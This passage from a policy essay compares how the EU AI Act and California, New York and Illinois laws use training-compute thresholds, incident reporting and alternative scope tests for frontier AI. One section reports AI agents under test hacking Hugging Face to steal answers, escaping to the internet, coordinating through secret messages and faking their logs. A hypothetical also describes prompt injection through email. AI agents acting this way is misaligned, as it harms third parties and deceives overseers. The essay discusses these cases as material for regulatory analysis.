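- results on benchmarks, including how autonomous the model is and what tools it can use
- its reach in the EU market, which the Act presumes to be high once 10,000 registered business users in the EU have access
- the number of registered end users

The annex doesn't weight its criteria, so a developer can't calculate whether the Commission will designate its model. A developer can request a reassessment only six months or more after designation, and only with new reasons. The arrangement resembles the mixture that Koops favours, with a precise number for ordinary cases and an open standard for the rest. The Commission could use the open standard to designate a small but dangerous model if it notices the model.

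### What the strict tier requires

The scope test depends on a technical feature, but the duties are much more neutral. The Act requires evaluation methods that reflect the state of the art and an adequate level of cybersecurity, but it doesn't prescribe a particular test or safeguard. A company could reduce the risk of misuse by changing the training data, monitoring its customers or refusing to release the model for download.

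These duties are close to performance standards, but they don't specify a result that can be measured. An inspector can time how long a drone takes to stop, but has to use judgment to decide whether cybersecurity is "adequate". This is one reason the Act offers developers a code of practice with more detail.

The model rules began to apply in August 2025, although developers of models already on the market have until August 2027 to comply. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine a developer up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual turnover or 15 million euros, whichever is higher.

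### When modifying a model makes a company its provider

Under an indicative rule in the Commission's guidelines, a firm that modifies another company's general-purpose model becomes the provider of the result if the modification used more than a third of the compute that went into training the original. The rule keeps firms that make smaller changes from taking on all the duties of a developer. Otherwise, a bank that fine-tuned a model on its own documents would have to write technical documentation for it.

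For an original model trained with 1.2 × 10^25 operations, the limit is 4 × 10^24. A bank that fine-tunes this model with 10^22 operations, less than a thousandth of the original compute, is far below the limit. A company that continues the training with 5 × 10^24 operations exceeds it and becomes a provider, but has to document only the change, including any new training data. Because the original was in the strict tier, the company also has to notify the Commission and take on that tier's duties.

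Often the firm can't find out how much compute the original took. The guidelines then replace the unknown figure with a threshold:

- If the original is in the strict tier, the limit is a third of 10^25, or about 3.3 × 10^24.
- For any other general-purpose model, the limit is a third of 10^23, or about 3.3 × 10^22.

A relative limit has odd results for very large models. If the original model took 2 × 10^26 operations to train, a firm could use 6 × 10^25 to modify it and still be under a third. If the firm trained its own model from scratch, the presumption would apply at 10^25. A firm that doesn't know the original model's training compute would also face a limit twenty times lower than one that does.

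The rule makes some sense, because the original developer remains responsible for its own model and the fraction measures how far the new model departs from the original. Fine-tuning usually takes so little compute that, for now, most firms that do it are not providers under the rule.

### Where the American figure came from

President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023 introduced the threshold of 10^26 operations into American policy. Companies that used more operations than this to train a model had to tell the Department of Commerce about the training, the protection of the model's parameters and the results of red-teaming. The threshold was 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequence data, such as DNA. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

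California's legislature passed Senate Bill 1047 in 2024, but Governor Newsom vetoed it. The bill covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations at a cost of more than $100 million. It also covered models made by fine-tuning a covered model with at least 3 × 10^25 operations at a cost of more than $10 million. It would have forbidden a developer to release a model that posed an unreasonable risk of causing or enabling critical harm.

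Its successor, Senate Bill 53, became law in September 2025. *California Enacts Major AI Safety Legislation for Frontier AI Developers* (2025), a summary by the law firm Wilson Sonsini, calls it a pared-back version of the vetoed bill. The legislature also narrowed the new bill through amendments that, according to a California State Assembly committee analysis, removed foundation models below the compute threshold and merged a separate definition of dangerous capabilities into the definition of catastrophic risk.

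### California's compute and revenue tests

California's compute test applies only to foundation models. AGORA's copy of the statute defines these as models trained on a broad data set, designed for general output, and adaptable to a wide range of tasks. A climate model would therefore not be a frontier model, even if it used 10^27 operations.

Later training also counts, so a model can exceed the 10^26-operation threshold after its original training run. For example, a developer that trains a model with 9 × 10^25 operations and then uses 1.5 × 10^25 for reinforcement learning reaches a total of 1.05 × 10^26.

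The answer is less clear if one company does the original training and another adds the rest. The statute defines a frontier developer as a person who trains a frontier model and "has used, or intends to use" enough computing power to meet the threshold. The original company used 9 × 10^25 operations and the second used 1.5 × 10^25, so neither met the threshold alone. On a literal reading, the finished model is a frontier model, but neither company is a frontier developer. The EU's one-third rule also leaves out the second company, because it added only a sixth of the original computing power, but the original developer is still in the EU's strict tier.

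A company becomes a frontier developer when it begins a run that it intends to take past the threshold. All frontier developers have some duties:

- They must publish a transparency report when they release a new or substantially modified frontier model, stating such things as its release date, languages, intended uses and restrictions.
- They must report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, and must warn an appropriate authority within 24 hours if an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury.
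- They may not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from their models.
- They may not silence or punish employees responsible for safety who report serious dangers.

The employee protections are broader than the rest of the statute. They apply at frontier developers but cover dangers from any of a developer's foundation models, including those trained with fewer than 10^26 operations.

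The fuller duties apply to large frontier developers, which are those with more than $500 million in gross revenue in the previous calendar year. This includes the revenue of affiliates, which are companies that control the developer, that it controls, or that share a controlling owner with it. An AI laboratory that earns nothing therefore counts as large if its parent company has enough revenue, whatever the parent's business. Investment doesn't count as revenue, so an independent start-up can raise billions without becoming large. Because the test uses the previous year's revenue, a company that earns $400 million in 2026 and $3 billion in 2027 doesn't become large until January 2028.

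Large frontier developers must write, publish and follow a "frontier AI framework", and review it every year. The framework must explain how they identify dangerous capabilities, apply safeguards, use outside assessors, protect unreleased models from theft and manage risks from using models inside the company. They must also summarise their risk assessments in their transparency reports and send the state a summary of any assessment of risks from internal use, by default every three months.

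The statute's civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation applies only to large frontier developers. A smaller frontier developer that conceals an incident breaks the law, but the attorney general can't fine it under this provision. Employees can sue a frontier developer of any size for retaliation.

### Duties to manage catastrophic risk

Although California's scope test is specific, it defines the danger by its effects. A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must also have done one of three things:

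- given expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- carried out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, without meaningful human oversight
- evaded the control of its developer or user

Under the statute, each large developer chooses its own thresholds for dangerous capabilities and its own safeguards, and the state can penalise it for not following them. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report, describes this as trusting companies to design their own risk management while giving public bodies the means to check the companies' claims. The state prescribes neither a safety result, such as a maximum level of risk, nor the means of achieving one, so the statute is neither a performance standard nor a design standard in the usual sense.

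Letting developers write their own safety promises leaves them free to adopt better methods as they appear, which is one aim of technology neutrality. But it also gives them a reason to be vague, because a developer that promises to delay any model with a certain score on a weapons test risks a penalty if it breaks the promise, while one that promises to "consider appropriate measures" risks much less.

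SB 1047's ban on releasing unreasonably dangerous models was closer to an outcome-based duty. SB 53 dropped the ban and kept the compute threshold.

### New York and the deleted distillation clause

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act originally used different tests, according to A&O Shearman's *New York Enacts Responsible AI Safety and Education Act*. The act defined a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 operations at a compute cost of more than $100 million. A model distilled from such a model also counted if its own compute cost more than $5 million. The law applied to companies that had trained at least one frontier model and had spent more than $100 million on compute in total.

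The distillation clause would have extended the law to models trained with far fewer than 10^26 operations. At Heim and Koessler's 2024 price of about $7 million for 10^25 operations, $5 million buys about 7 × 10^24, a fourteenth of the main threshold. For ordinary frontier models, the cost test would have narrowed the law. A run of 10^26 operations cost about $70 million at that price, so a developer could have passed the compute threshold without passing the cost threshold. As computing became cheaper, more models would have fallen outside the law each year.

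New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 after agreeing with legislators to amend it. According to Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026), the March 2026 amendment removed the distillation clause and the cost test, which left the act with California's definition of a frontier model. A distilled model now counts only if its own training uses more than 10^26 operations. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* adds that the amendment narrowed the group of developers with additional duties by basing it on revenue instead of compute spending. The group no longer includes companies that spend heavily on training but sell little.

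In the amended text (New York State Senate, 2026), the legislature also removed the original bill's ban on large developers deploying a frontier model if this would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Like California, New York kept its compute test but dropped the duty that depended most directly on danger.

New York's law covers only models developed, deployed or operated at least partly in the state, and it exempts accredited universities when they do academic research. A large frontier developer must also file a disclosure statement with a new office in the Department of Financial Services and pay a share of that office's costs. It may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in New York without a current statement. The statement identifies the company, its owners and its contacts, so filing it is a form of registration rather than a safety approval. The attorney general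 can seek up to $1 million for a large developer's first violation and up to $3 million for later ones.

### Illinois and its audits

Illinois adopted the same two thresholds in July 2026, but the wording of its *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* differs slightly. The Act defines a frontier developer as a person who trains a frontier model "using computing power that meets the technical specifications" and omits the phrase about how much compute that person has used. Because the specifications include the original training run, the company that added 1.5 × 10^25 operations to someone else's model might be a frontier developer in Illinois, though a court would have to decide.

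Illinois also requires large frontier developers to pay for an independent audit every year. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) calls this a significant step beyond the other two states' laws. Neither the developer nor the auditor may have a financial interest in the other, and payment can't depend on the result. The auditor can see unredacted documents. The developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the audit report within 30 days of receiving it.

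An auditor checks whether the developer has met the requirements of the statute's section on frameworks, including that the developer follow its own framework. A company with a weak framework could pass. But the audit report must also assess the company's internal controls in detail, which gives the auditor some room to criticise a company that meets the statute's requirements but manages risk badly.

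The state laws differ in several other duties:

| | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starts to apply | January 2026 for most provisions | January 2027 | January 2027; frameworks and audits in January 2028 |
| Usual deadline for incident reports | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Registration of large frontier developers | None | Renewed every two years | Renewed every year |
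| Annual independent audit | No | No | Yes |

The Illinois General Assembly's engrossed bill, an earlier version of the act, set the same maximum penalties as New York's law and made missing an audit a violation in itself.

Lawyers differ on how uniform the state laws are. Levi and colleagues see an emerging patchwork, while Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) calls the three laws substantially harmonised and, in effect, a national standard. Both descriptions are fair. The states agree almost word for word on which models and companies to cover, but New York's deadline is shorter than California's 15 days.

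### Three models under two laws

Three hypothetical models show how differently the EU and California tests work. The company behind each one sells it in both places and has trained no larger model.

A small company makes the first model by distillation. The model has 20 billion parameters and trains on 5 trillion tokens, which takes 6 × 10^23 operations. The company generated those tokens with a 400-billion-parameter model it had downloaded, which took another 4 × 10^24 operations. If the data stay private, the EU counts the operations used to generate them towards the 10^25 threshold, giving a total of 4.6 × 10^24.

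A company with $40 billion in annual revenue trains the second model with 6 × 10^25 operations. A start-up with $20 million in revenue and rich investors trains the third with 2 × 10^26 operations.

| Model | EU AI Act | California |
|---|---|---|
| Small distilled model, 4.6 × 10^24 with synthetic data | General-purpose model with basic duties; the Commission could designate it as having systemic risk | Not a frontier model, so no duties |
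| Large company's model, 6 × 10^25 | Presumed systemic risk; notification and the strict tier's duties, unless the company rebuts the presumption | Not a frontier model, so no duties despite the revenue |
| Start-up's model, 2 × 10^26 | Presumed systemic risk; the same duties as the large company | Frontier model; basic report, incident reporting, honest statements and employee protection, but no framework |

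The EU is stricter in every row, and the two laws lead to opposite results for the second model. The large company can afford a framework and assessors, but California's revenue test applies only after a model has met the compute test.

California's treatment of the start-up is harder to defend on grounds of risk. The start-up's model used more than three times as much compute as the large company's, and revenue doesn't affect whether a model could help someone build a weapon. The revenue test protects small companies from expensive paperwork, but this start-up could probably have afforded to write a framework, since the chips for its run would have cost about $140 million at Heim and Koessler's 2024 price. New York's original law would have given the start-up the full duties because of that spending.

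California's law does not cover the distilled model. New York's deleted clause would not have covered it either, because all 4.6 × 10^24 operations would have cost only about $3 million. In the EU, the Commission could designate the model under Annex XIII if it performed unusually well or had very many users. California has no such power over individual models, although the legislature wrote in its findings that models from smaller companies or behind the frontier might one day pose catastrophic risks and need further legislation.

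### The federal proposals

Congress has not enacted a frontier AI law, but members have made three major proposals. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that all three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations for advanced AI, and give the government power to block dangerous models. None would override stronger state laws.

The FRONTIER Act's requirements depend on both whether a model is at the frontier and how large its developer is. *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026), from Rep. Jay Obernolte's office, announced the original bill in July. According to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026), the bill's duties increase with the developer's size and include model cards, risk frameworks, independent audits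 and incident reports. Representative Lori Trahan has since revised the bill. Hashim and colleagues consider it the least prescriptive of the three proposals.

An earlier draft, part of a larger package called the Great American AI Act, counted a company as a frontier developer only if it had more than $50 million in gross revenue, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. The hypothetical start-up would have had no duties as a frontier developer, even with a model above the 10^26 threshold. The draft was broader than the state laws in other respects. A risk could be catastrophic even if the deaths or damage did not arise from a single incident, and a critical safety incident did not require actual harm.

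Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a developer releases an advanced AI model. Hashim and colleagues call this a full licensing regime and say it would in effect formalise the Trump administration's current approach. The scope test matters more in a licensing law than in California's law. If California's test wrongly covers a harmless model from a small company, the company must publish a short report and report serious incidents. Under a licensing law, the same mistake could delay the model's release, and a dangerous model that the test missed could be released without review.

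The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft from Representatives Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy, also applies to advanced AI. It would place government evaluators inside AI companies and make developers liable for unintended actions of their models that harm others. This liability depends on the outcome, whatever safeguards the developer chose. If it were the only duty, the law would have less need for a compute threshold, since the developer of a model that never hurt anyone would owe nothing. But the government has to decide which companies to send evaluators to before any harm occurs, so it still needs some test of which models are advanced.

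## What the compute thresholds miss and what they include needlessly

The frontier AI laws may now miss some of the leading companies' models. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, said in December 2026 that most of the Claude models the company released that year used fewer than 10^26 operations in training, and that some of these were at the frontier. He is in a good position to know, and he helped write the 2020 paper that established how loss falls as compute grows. If he is right, some frontier Claude models fall outside California's definition of a frontier model, which requires more than 10^26 operations.

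The definition then fails by the statute's own standard. The California Department of Technology's *Transparency in Frontier AI Act* reproduces the section that states the definition's purpose, which is to cover "foundation models at the frontier of artificial intelligence development".

If only "most" Claude models are below California's threshold of 10^26 operations, some may be above it. If Anthropic has trained even one such model, it is a frontier developer and, with its revenue, a large one, so it must have a safety framework. But California requires release reports and incident reports only for models above the threshold. Anthropic may publish a report on a Claude model below it, but the state can't require one. Europe's strict tier could still include the same model because it starts at 10^25.

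McCandlish gave no totals for individual models, so we can't tell how much lower California's threshold would need to be to include them. If the frontier models used 9 × 10^25 operations, a slightly lower threshold would be enough, but if they used 2 × 10^25, the current one is five times too high. The counting method also matters, because a model can exceed the threshold under California's method but fall below it when only pre-training is counted. McCandlish's statement also supports Anthropic's own position, since the company has proposed a threshold of 10^25 for large developers.

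### The Hugging Face incident

In the summer of 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts open-source AI models. *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026), an article for the San Francisco news site Mission Local, reports that the agents were taking an internal cybersecurity test and attacked Hugging Face to steal the answers. They exploited a software flaw to get onto the internet without permission, left each other secret messages on a message board and faked parts of their activity logs. About 1,200 agents found the message board, and 700 joined the attack.

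California's Senate Bill 53 did not require OpenAI to report any of this. At a hearing in August, Jonathan Snow of the Governor's Office of Emergency Services said that the hack "did not meet the threshold" for reporting. The evidence suggests that he was referring to a part of the law other than its compute threshold.

The statute requires developers to report critical safety incidents, but according to *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026), a loss of control generally counts only if it leads to injuries or damages. Mission Local gives physical injury and death as examples of harms that count. The agents stole test answers, and nobody was hurt.

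A developer can also have a duty to report when its model deceives it, and these agents had falsified their logs. But the statute excludes deception in an evaluation designed to elicit it. OpenAI's evaluation tested hacking, so a lawyer could argue that the exclusion didn't apply. The deception must also demonstrate a materially increased catastrophic risk, which gives the state another reason to decide that no report was required.

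The Office of Emergency Services later told Mission Local that SB 53 "is not intended to make every cybersecurity incident involving an AI company reportable". This explanation is about the kind of incident and doesn't mention training compute. Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53 and the vetoed SB 1047, believes that SB 1047 would have covered the hack, though he was running for Congress at the time and had an obvious interest in saying so. SB 1047 used the same figure of 10^26 operations, so if he is right, it would have covered the hack because of its other provisions. The definition of a reportable incident is the likely reason SB 53 didn't cover the hack, and a lower compute threshold would not have helped.

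OpenAI had no duty to report, so the public learned only what it chose to disclose. The company let two research organisations, METR and Redwood Research, investigate, but only for the 18 days from 26 June to 13 July. It had noticed irregular activity in May. The investigators also agreed not to examine how well its safeguards had worked. Anthropic and Meta have since disclosed incidents in which their systems gained unauthorised access to other organisations, and Mission Local reports that SB 53 didn't cover those either.

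OpenAI had lobbied against SB 53, but in August it asked California to strengthen the law. The company wanted developers to monitor new models for serious incidents during training and evaluation, and to meet stronger cybersecurity requirements throughout development. In November, the Governor of California announced recommendations that include wider incident reporting (*Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*, 2026). Ziosi also thinks the state must make sure it gets enough information about serious incidents.

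Some of these proposals would cost more than others. OpenAI said its own stronger safeguards had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research", and Darren Kimura, a chief executive interviewed by Quiroz-Gutierrez, doubted that competitors could absorb such costs as easily as OpenAI. Continuous monitoring of training runs might well favour large companies. Requiring developers to tell the state when a model has broken into someone else's servers would cost far less, since they would only have to report what they already know.

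### Why capable models can use less training compute

Better methods let developers reach the same ability with fewer operations. *Complete guide to the California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, a summary of the state's 2025 expert report, cites the Chinese model DeepSeek R1 as evidence that the compute needed for a given level of performance has declined. If this requirement halved every year, an ability that takes 1.2 × 10^26 operations today would take 6 × 10^25 next year, which is below California's threshold, and 7.5 × 10^24 after four years, which is below the EU's as well. The halving rate is only an illustration, but any steady decline would eventually bring the ability below a fixed threshold.

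Distillation lowers the total in a different way, by training a small model on the output of a large one. The large model may need an enormous amount of varied text before it can solve hard algebra problems reliably. It can then write out thousands of clear solutions, and a small model that trains on them gets far more algebra per token than it would from ordinary web pages. Neither law normally adds the large model's training compute to the small model's total. The hypothetical distilled model with 20 billion parameters needed only 6 × 10^23 operations of its own. If the large model took 10^26, the small one used less than a hundredth as much. The small model will usually be weaker on problems unlike those in its training data. Meyers and colleagues nonetheless name distillation, along with fine-tuning and specialised small models, as a reason why training compute may quickly become a poor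 proxy for risk.

Developers have also moved more of the computation to the time when the model answers. A dense model with 100 billion parameters uses about 10^14 operations for a 500-token answer. If it makes a hundred attempts and reasons for 50,000 tokens in each, it uses 10^18, or ten thousand times as many, while its training compute stays the same.

The extra attempts are most useful when a computer can check the answer. Take a programming task that the model gets right 5 percent of the time, with automatic tests that recognise a working program. If the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of a hundred succeeds is

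1 − 0.95^100 ≈ 99.4 percent.

In practice the attempts are not independent, because a model tends to repeat its mistakes, so the real gain is smaller, though it can still be large enough to matter. Across ten million such tasks, the inference compute would add up to 10^25 operations, about as much as training the model took. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) finds that neither the EU's threshold nor the revoked American executive order addresses inference.

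An agent can do more than its underlying model alone because it runs the model in a loop, gives it tools such as a web browser, and stores information for later steps. One product may use several models, perhaps one to plan, another to write code and a third to check the result. Both thresholds apply to each model separately, although the user relies on the combination. This matters because a combined system can gain abilities without any further training, as in the Hugging Face attack, where the message board let hundreds of agents coordinate.

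Ansari also lists compression, which fits abilities that once required a data centre into models that run on consumer hardware. He argues that together these changes make it "empirically false at the frontier" that training compute determines capability. That is fair if "determines" means that nothing else matters. But more training still makes a model better when the method stays the same, and Ansari wants to keep compute thresholds as a preliminary screen. Heim and Koessler likewise defend compute only as a first filter, but a threshold that misses frontier models fails even at that.

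### Harmful systems that never needed much compute

Some systems that use very little computing have done serious damage. *Bigger Might Not Be Better* (van der Geest, 2025) describes a fairly simple algorithm that the Dutch tax agency used to look for benefits fraud. It scored people on attributes such as income and dual nationality. The agency wrongly pursued many families for debts, and van der Geest links the system to family separations and suicides. She also gives a hypothetical example of a small language model that screens asylum applications, where an error could deny someone protection.

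These are good reasons not to base all AI law on compute, but they are weaker objections to a compute threshold in a statute about catastrophic risk. California's legislature meant SB 53 to prevent weapons attacks and loss of control, not to fix problems in a benefits office. Europe has separate rules for high-risk uses, which apply regardless of model size. Van der Geest's objection is strongest where lawmakers pass a frontier law and then consider AI dealt with.

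### Incidents below the EU's strict tier

The EU ties incident reporting to its compute threshold, so only developers of models with systemic risk have to report serious incidents. According to Meyers and colleagues, these developers must report incidents caused by a model's development as well as by its use.

Suppose a software firm builds an office assistant on a general-purpose model trained with 9 × 10^24 operations. The model has a flaw that makes it follow instructions hidden in incoming emails, and one such email makes the assistant erase an architecture practice's drawings. The firm complains to the model's developer, which finds the flaw and realises that three hundred other products have it too.

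The developer does not have to report the incident, and the Act's model rules do not require it to warn its other customers. The software firm also has few duties. The Act requires providers of high-risk systems to report serious incidents, normally within 15 days of becoming aware of them, but an office assistant is not on the list of high-risk uses. Under general product surveillance law, the firm must tell the authorities if it has reason to believe that the assistant endangers health, safety or fundamental rights, though the loss of drawings may not qualify as such a danger.

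If training the same model had taken 1.1 × 10^25 operations, the developer would have been in the strict tier and would have had to report the incident if it was serious enough, even though the flaw and the damage would have been the same. The Act still wouldn't specifically require the developer to warn the other three hundred firms. They would depend on the authorities, their contracts or the developer's goodwill to learn of the flaw.

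Meyers and colleagues suggest that the legislature may have wanted to keep the burden low and leave reporting to whoever can best tell whether the model or the system is at fault. This makes sense for monitoring, since a developer cannot watch every customer's product, but less so once the developer has found the flaw and knows more about it than anyone else.

### Rules that do not assume one supply chain

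Meyers and colleagues trace part of this problem to the fixed chain of developer, provider and deployer that the Act assumes. The Act also barely addresses the cloud services and model platforms that many companies now get their models from, although a platform hosting thousands of models could be the first to notice that several customers have the same problem.

They prefer to leave the division of work open, which they call "value-chain neutrality", and they apply this most fully after a product is on sale. Every company in the chain should then have to share what the others need to meet their duties and deal with an incident. Before the sale, one company may still carry the main responsibility, so that several companies don't run the same tests.

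In the office assistant's case, the developer would have to share its finding with the firms that use the model, whether training took 9 × 10^24 operations or 1.1 × 10^25. A platform that hosted the model might have to help find those firms. The paper recommends official guidance and templates for such exchanges, and possibly a way to settle disputes. It also recommends a shared system for reporting incidents across industries, with protection for trade secrets.

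Amazon, Microsoft, the IT services company TCS and the Belgian telecom regulator IBPT supported or contributed to the project, though the paper says none of them is responsible for its contents. Amazon and Microsoft sell access to other companies' models, so they have an interest in flexible roles. But the proposal isn't simply a request for lighter rules, because the paper also draws attention to the platforms they run, and a duty to share information about incidents would put some burden on them.

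The proposal would fill much of the reporting gap, and it sensibly distinguishes between the time before and after sale. But it would be harder to enforce than a law that names one company to report. Under a general duty to share relevant information, each company could say it thought another had filed the missing report, so an official would not know whom to fine. Information about incidents also cannot replace a scope test for safety evaluations, because someone has to choose which models to evaluate before anything has gone wrong.

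### Models that cross the line as computing gets cheaper

A fixed threshold also covers more companies over time. The law firm Orrick's guide *California’s Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) warns of "scope creep" as advances in computing and continued investment take more models past 10^26 operations. Reason Foundation's *California’s AI law works by staying narrow* praises the statute's clear and narrow scope but adds that it is narrow "for now". LawAI's *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group* (2025), a comment on California's expert report, defends thresholds as a way to keep policy proportionate but considers numerical thresholds especially likely to become obsolete.

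Better algorithms and cheaper chips therefore push a fixed line towards opposite errors. Better algorithms bring dangerous abilities below the line, while cheaper chips bring ordinary companies above it. California could raise the number to spare the ordinary companies and would then miss more of the efficient models, or lower it with the reverse effect. (The statute already requires an official review of the definitions every year.)

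The thresholds may cover some models that were never dangerous. For example, a general model trained on badly chosen data might write passable product descriptions but fail at most other tasks. Heavily specialised programs are less likely to be covered needlessly, because the EU and California rules apply only to general models.

Older models are harder to judge. If one of the best models of 2026 could help an attacker write working ransomware, it will still be able to in 2030, though by then it will probably look mediocre and people may see the duties attached to it as a waste. It will add less risk only to the extent that attackers have better tools or defenders have repaired the weaknesses it could exploit.

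The EU defines high-impact capabilities by comparison with the most advanced models, so an older model would fall outside the definition as newer ones overtook it, however dangerous it remained. The 10^25 presumption still keeps that model in the strict tier unless its developer objects successfully. California's fixed compute threshold keeps the model covered permanently. Neither test depends on how much the model still adds to what an attacker can do.

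### The dispute over a line at 10^25

Anthropic's proposal to set the threshold for large developers at 10^25 operations has started a national argument over the number. EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* reports the 30 November response of Sacks, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration. He objected that the threshold would cover less capable systems, because it is about a hundredth of the roughly 10^27 operations used for leading models. He also said it would impose costs on smaller companies and independent developers, which rich laboratories can absorb more easily.

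The figure of 10^27 is hard to compare with McCandlish's statement. If some frontier Claude models used fewer than 10^26 operations, they were less than ten times above the proposed threshold. Both men could be right, because companies use different methods and one laboratory's best model may have needed far more compute than another's. But this undermines Sacks's first objection, because if models of similar ability can differ tenfold in training compute, only a threshold well below the largest training runs reliably includes the efficient ones.

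Sacks's point about costs depends on which companies count as large. A start-up with no revenue would owe nothing under a test like California's, which applies its full duties above $500 million in annual revenue. According to the California State Assembly analysis, an earlier version of SB 53 set the figure at $100 million, so a company with $200 million in revenue would have counted as large then but not under the $500 million test. Sacks would have a stronger case against a proposal with a low size threshold or none. Start-ups could also bear some costs indirectly if large developers raised their prices or restricted access to their models.

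His objection becomes more persuasive over time. If computing power per dollar keeps doubling every two years, a run of 10^25 operations will cost around $700,000 in 2031. A modest start-up could afford that, so the compute test would exclude hardly any serious developers. Small companies would depend almost entirely on the size condition for protection.

Anthropic's threshold would not solve the problem of missed models either. By rough estimates, DeepSeek V4-Pro and GLM-5 both fall below it. Their actual compute totals may be higher, but efficient models could also fall below 10^25.

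### Sorting the cases

Cases under California's compute test fall into four groups. "Hazardous" here includes any serious harm, not only the catastrophic risks the statute addresses.

| | Hazardous | Not hazardous, or barely |
|---|---|---|
| Covered | A general model above 10^26 that can carry out serious cyberattacks | A failed general model above 10^26; an old model that no longer adds anything to what attackers can do |
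| Not covered | A frontier model below 10^26 with the same dangerous abilities as its covered rivals; a distilled model that can write working ransomware; the Dutch benefits algorithm | A small translation model; a climate model of any size |

OpenAI's agents belong in the hazardous column, and their row depends on how much compute went into the underlying models. The row did not affect whether the hack had to be reported, because the hack did not count as a critical safety incident. A legislature that wants similar hacks reported has to change that definition, whatever it does about the compute threshold.

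Lowering the threshold to 10^25 operations would cover the efficient frontier models, which is the best argument for Anthropic's proposal. It would also cover weaker models from large companies, adding some cost even though those models pose little danger. The distilled model, at 6 × 10^23 operations, would still fall below the threshold. So would the Dutch algorithm, and a threshold low enough to cover it would also cover the translation model and almost all other software that learns from data.

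## Capability, company and user numbers as alternative tests

A legislature that wants to cover a small distilled model capable of writing ransomware, but not a small translation model, has to measure something other than training compute. It could test what models can do, look at the company that makes them, or count the people who use them. All three are more technology-neutral than training compute, but they become available at different times, and some are much harder for an outsider to check.

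### How the California report compared thresholds

At Governor Newsom's request, a working group of experts compared the options in *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025). The group sorted thresholds by what they measure and found a precedent for each kind in older law:

- Developer-level thresholds use a property of the company, such as its number of employees. American workplace safety rules excuse firms with ten or fewer employees from keeping certain injury logs.
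- Cost-level thresholds use what goes into the product, which for a model includes money and training compute. The Clean Air Act requires permits for plants that emit 100 or 250 tons of a pollutant a year, depending on the type of plant.
- Model-level thresholds use test results. Federal law limits lead in the accessible parts of children's products to 100 parts per million, which a laboratory can measure.
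- Impact-level thresholds use reach, as the EU's Digital Services Act does when it counts a platform's monthly users.

By default, the group advises choosing the measure that matches the law's purpose. A law meant to spare start-ups should use company size, and a law against the misuse of dangerous abilities should use test results. The group adds three practical considerations: how early anyone can know the figure, how hard it is to measure, and whether outsiders can verify it. LawAI's comment on a draft of the report proposed four more: how closely the measure tracks risk, how easily companies can evade it, how clearly they can predict the result, and how well the measure keeps up with technical change.

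The duties a law can impose depend on when a developer learns that the law applies. A developer that learns this only after release can't follow rules about choosing its training data. Verification matters because companies have an interest in whether the law covers them. The group cites earlier AI policy in New York as a warning that a law may have little effect if each company decides for itself whether it is covered. Compute is harder to verify than its supporters suggest, since an outside laboratory can repeat a test on a model but needs access to data-centre records to check a compute figure.

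The working group cautioned against using ordinary company measures. It thought compute might work best as an easy-to-apply first filter, if lawmakers used it at all. It considered test results and impact promising but saw practical problems with both.

### Capability tests

In a capability test, testers give the model tasks that resemble the harm and count how many it completes. To test for cyberattacks, they might build a copy of a company's network with known flaws and see whether the model can break in. The score doesn't depend on how the developer trained the model, so two equally capable models get the same score even if one was trained less efficiently. This is the closest of the alternatives to regulating outcomes, although it measures potential rather than actual harm.

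A capability score comes late, because testers need a model to test. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) adds that dangerous properties are likely to emerge during training, when it is hardest to tell what a model can do. Repeated testing would help, and in November 2026 the Governor of California recommended independent safety testing at every stage of training, development and deployment. A developer that discovered a dangerous ability halfway through a training run could still protect the model better against theft, but it could no longer change the data used in the first half.

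The score also depends on how well the testers draw out the model's abilities. A model with a 30 percent chance of solving each task in a hacking test would score about 30 percent with one attempt per task and about 66 percent with three independent attempts. Better tools or more time to reason could raise the score again. If a statute set the cut-off at 50 percent, whether it covered this model could depend on how the test was run. The statute or its guidance would therefore have to fix the number of attempts, the tools and the time. Even then, a low score would be weaker evidence than a high one, since attackers may later find a method that the testers didn't try.

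Chance also affects test results. If a test has 200 tasks and a model's true success rate is 48 percent, the model will reach a 50 percent cut-off in about three runs out of ten. A developer that could choose which run to submit would choose a low-scoring one. More tasks would reduce the noise, but someone would still have to justify treating a model as dangerous at 50 percent but not at 49.

A law that applies only to models with a known dangerous ability also gives developers a reason not to look for one. Ball and Ramakrishnan consider this especially harmful because the public depends on large developers for most of what it knows about the newest models. The legislature can avoid the problem by requiring developers to test for the ability, but then it needs a separate rule for who has to test. California's governor would have the state set baseline standards for all AI companies and require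 independent testing. Developers could then no longer avoid the law by not testing, but the developer of the translation model could have to pay for a hacking test.

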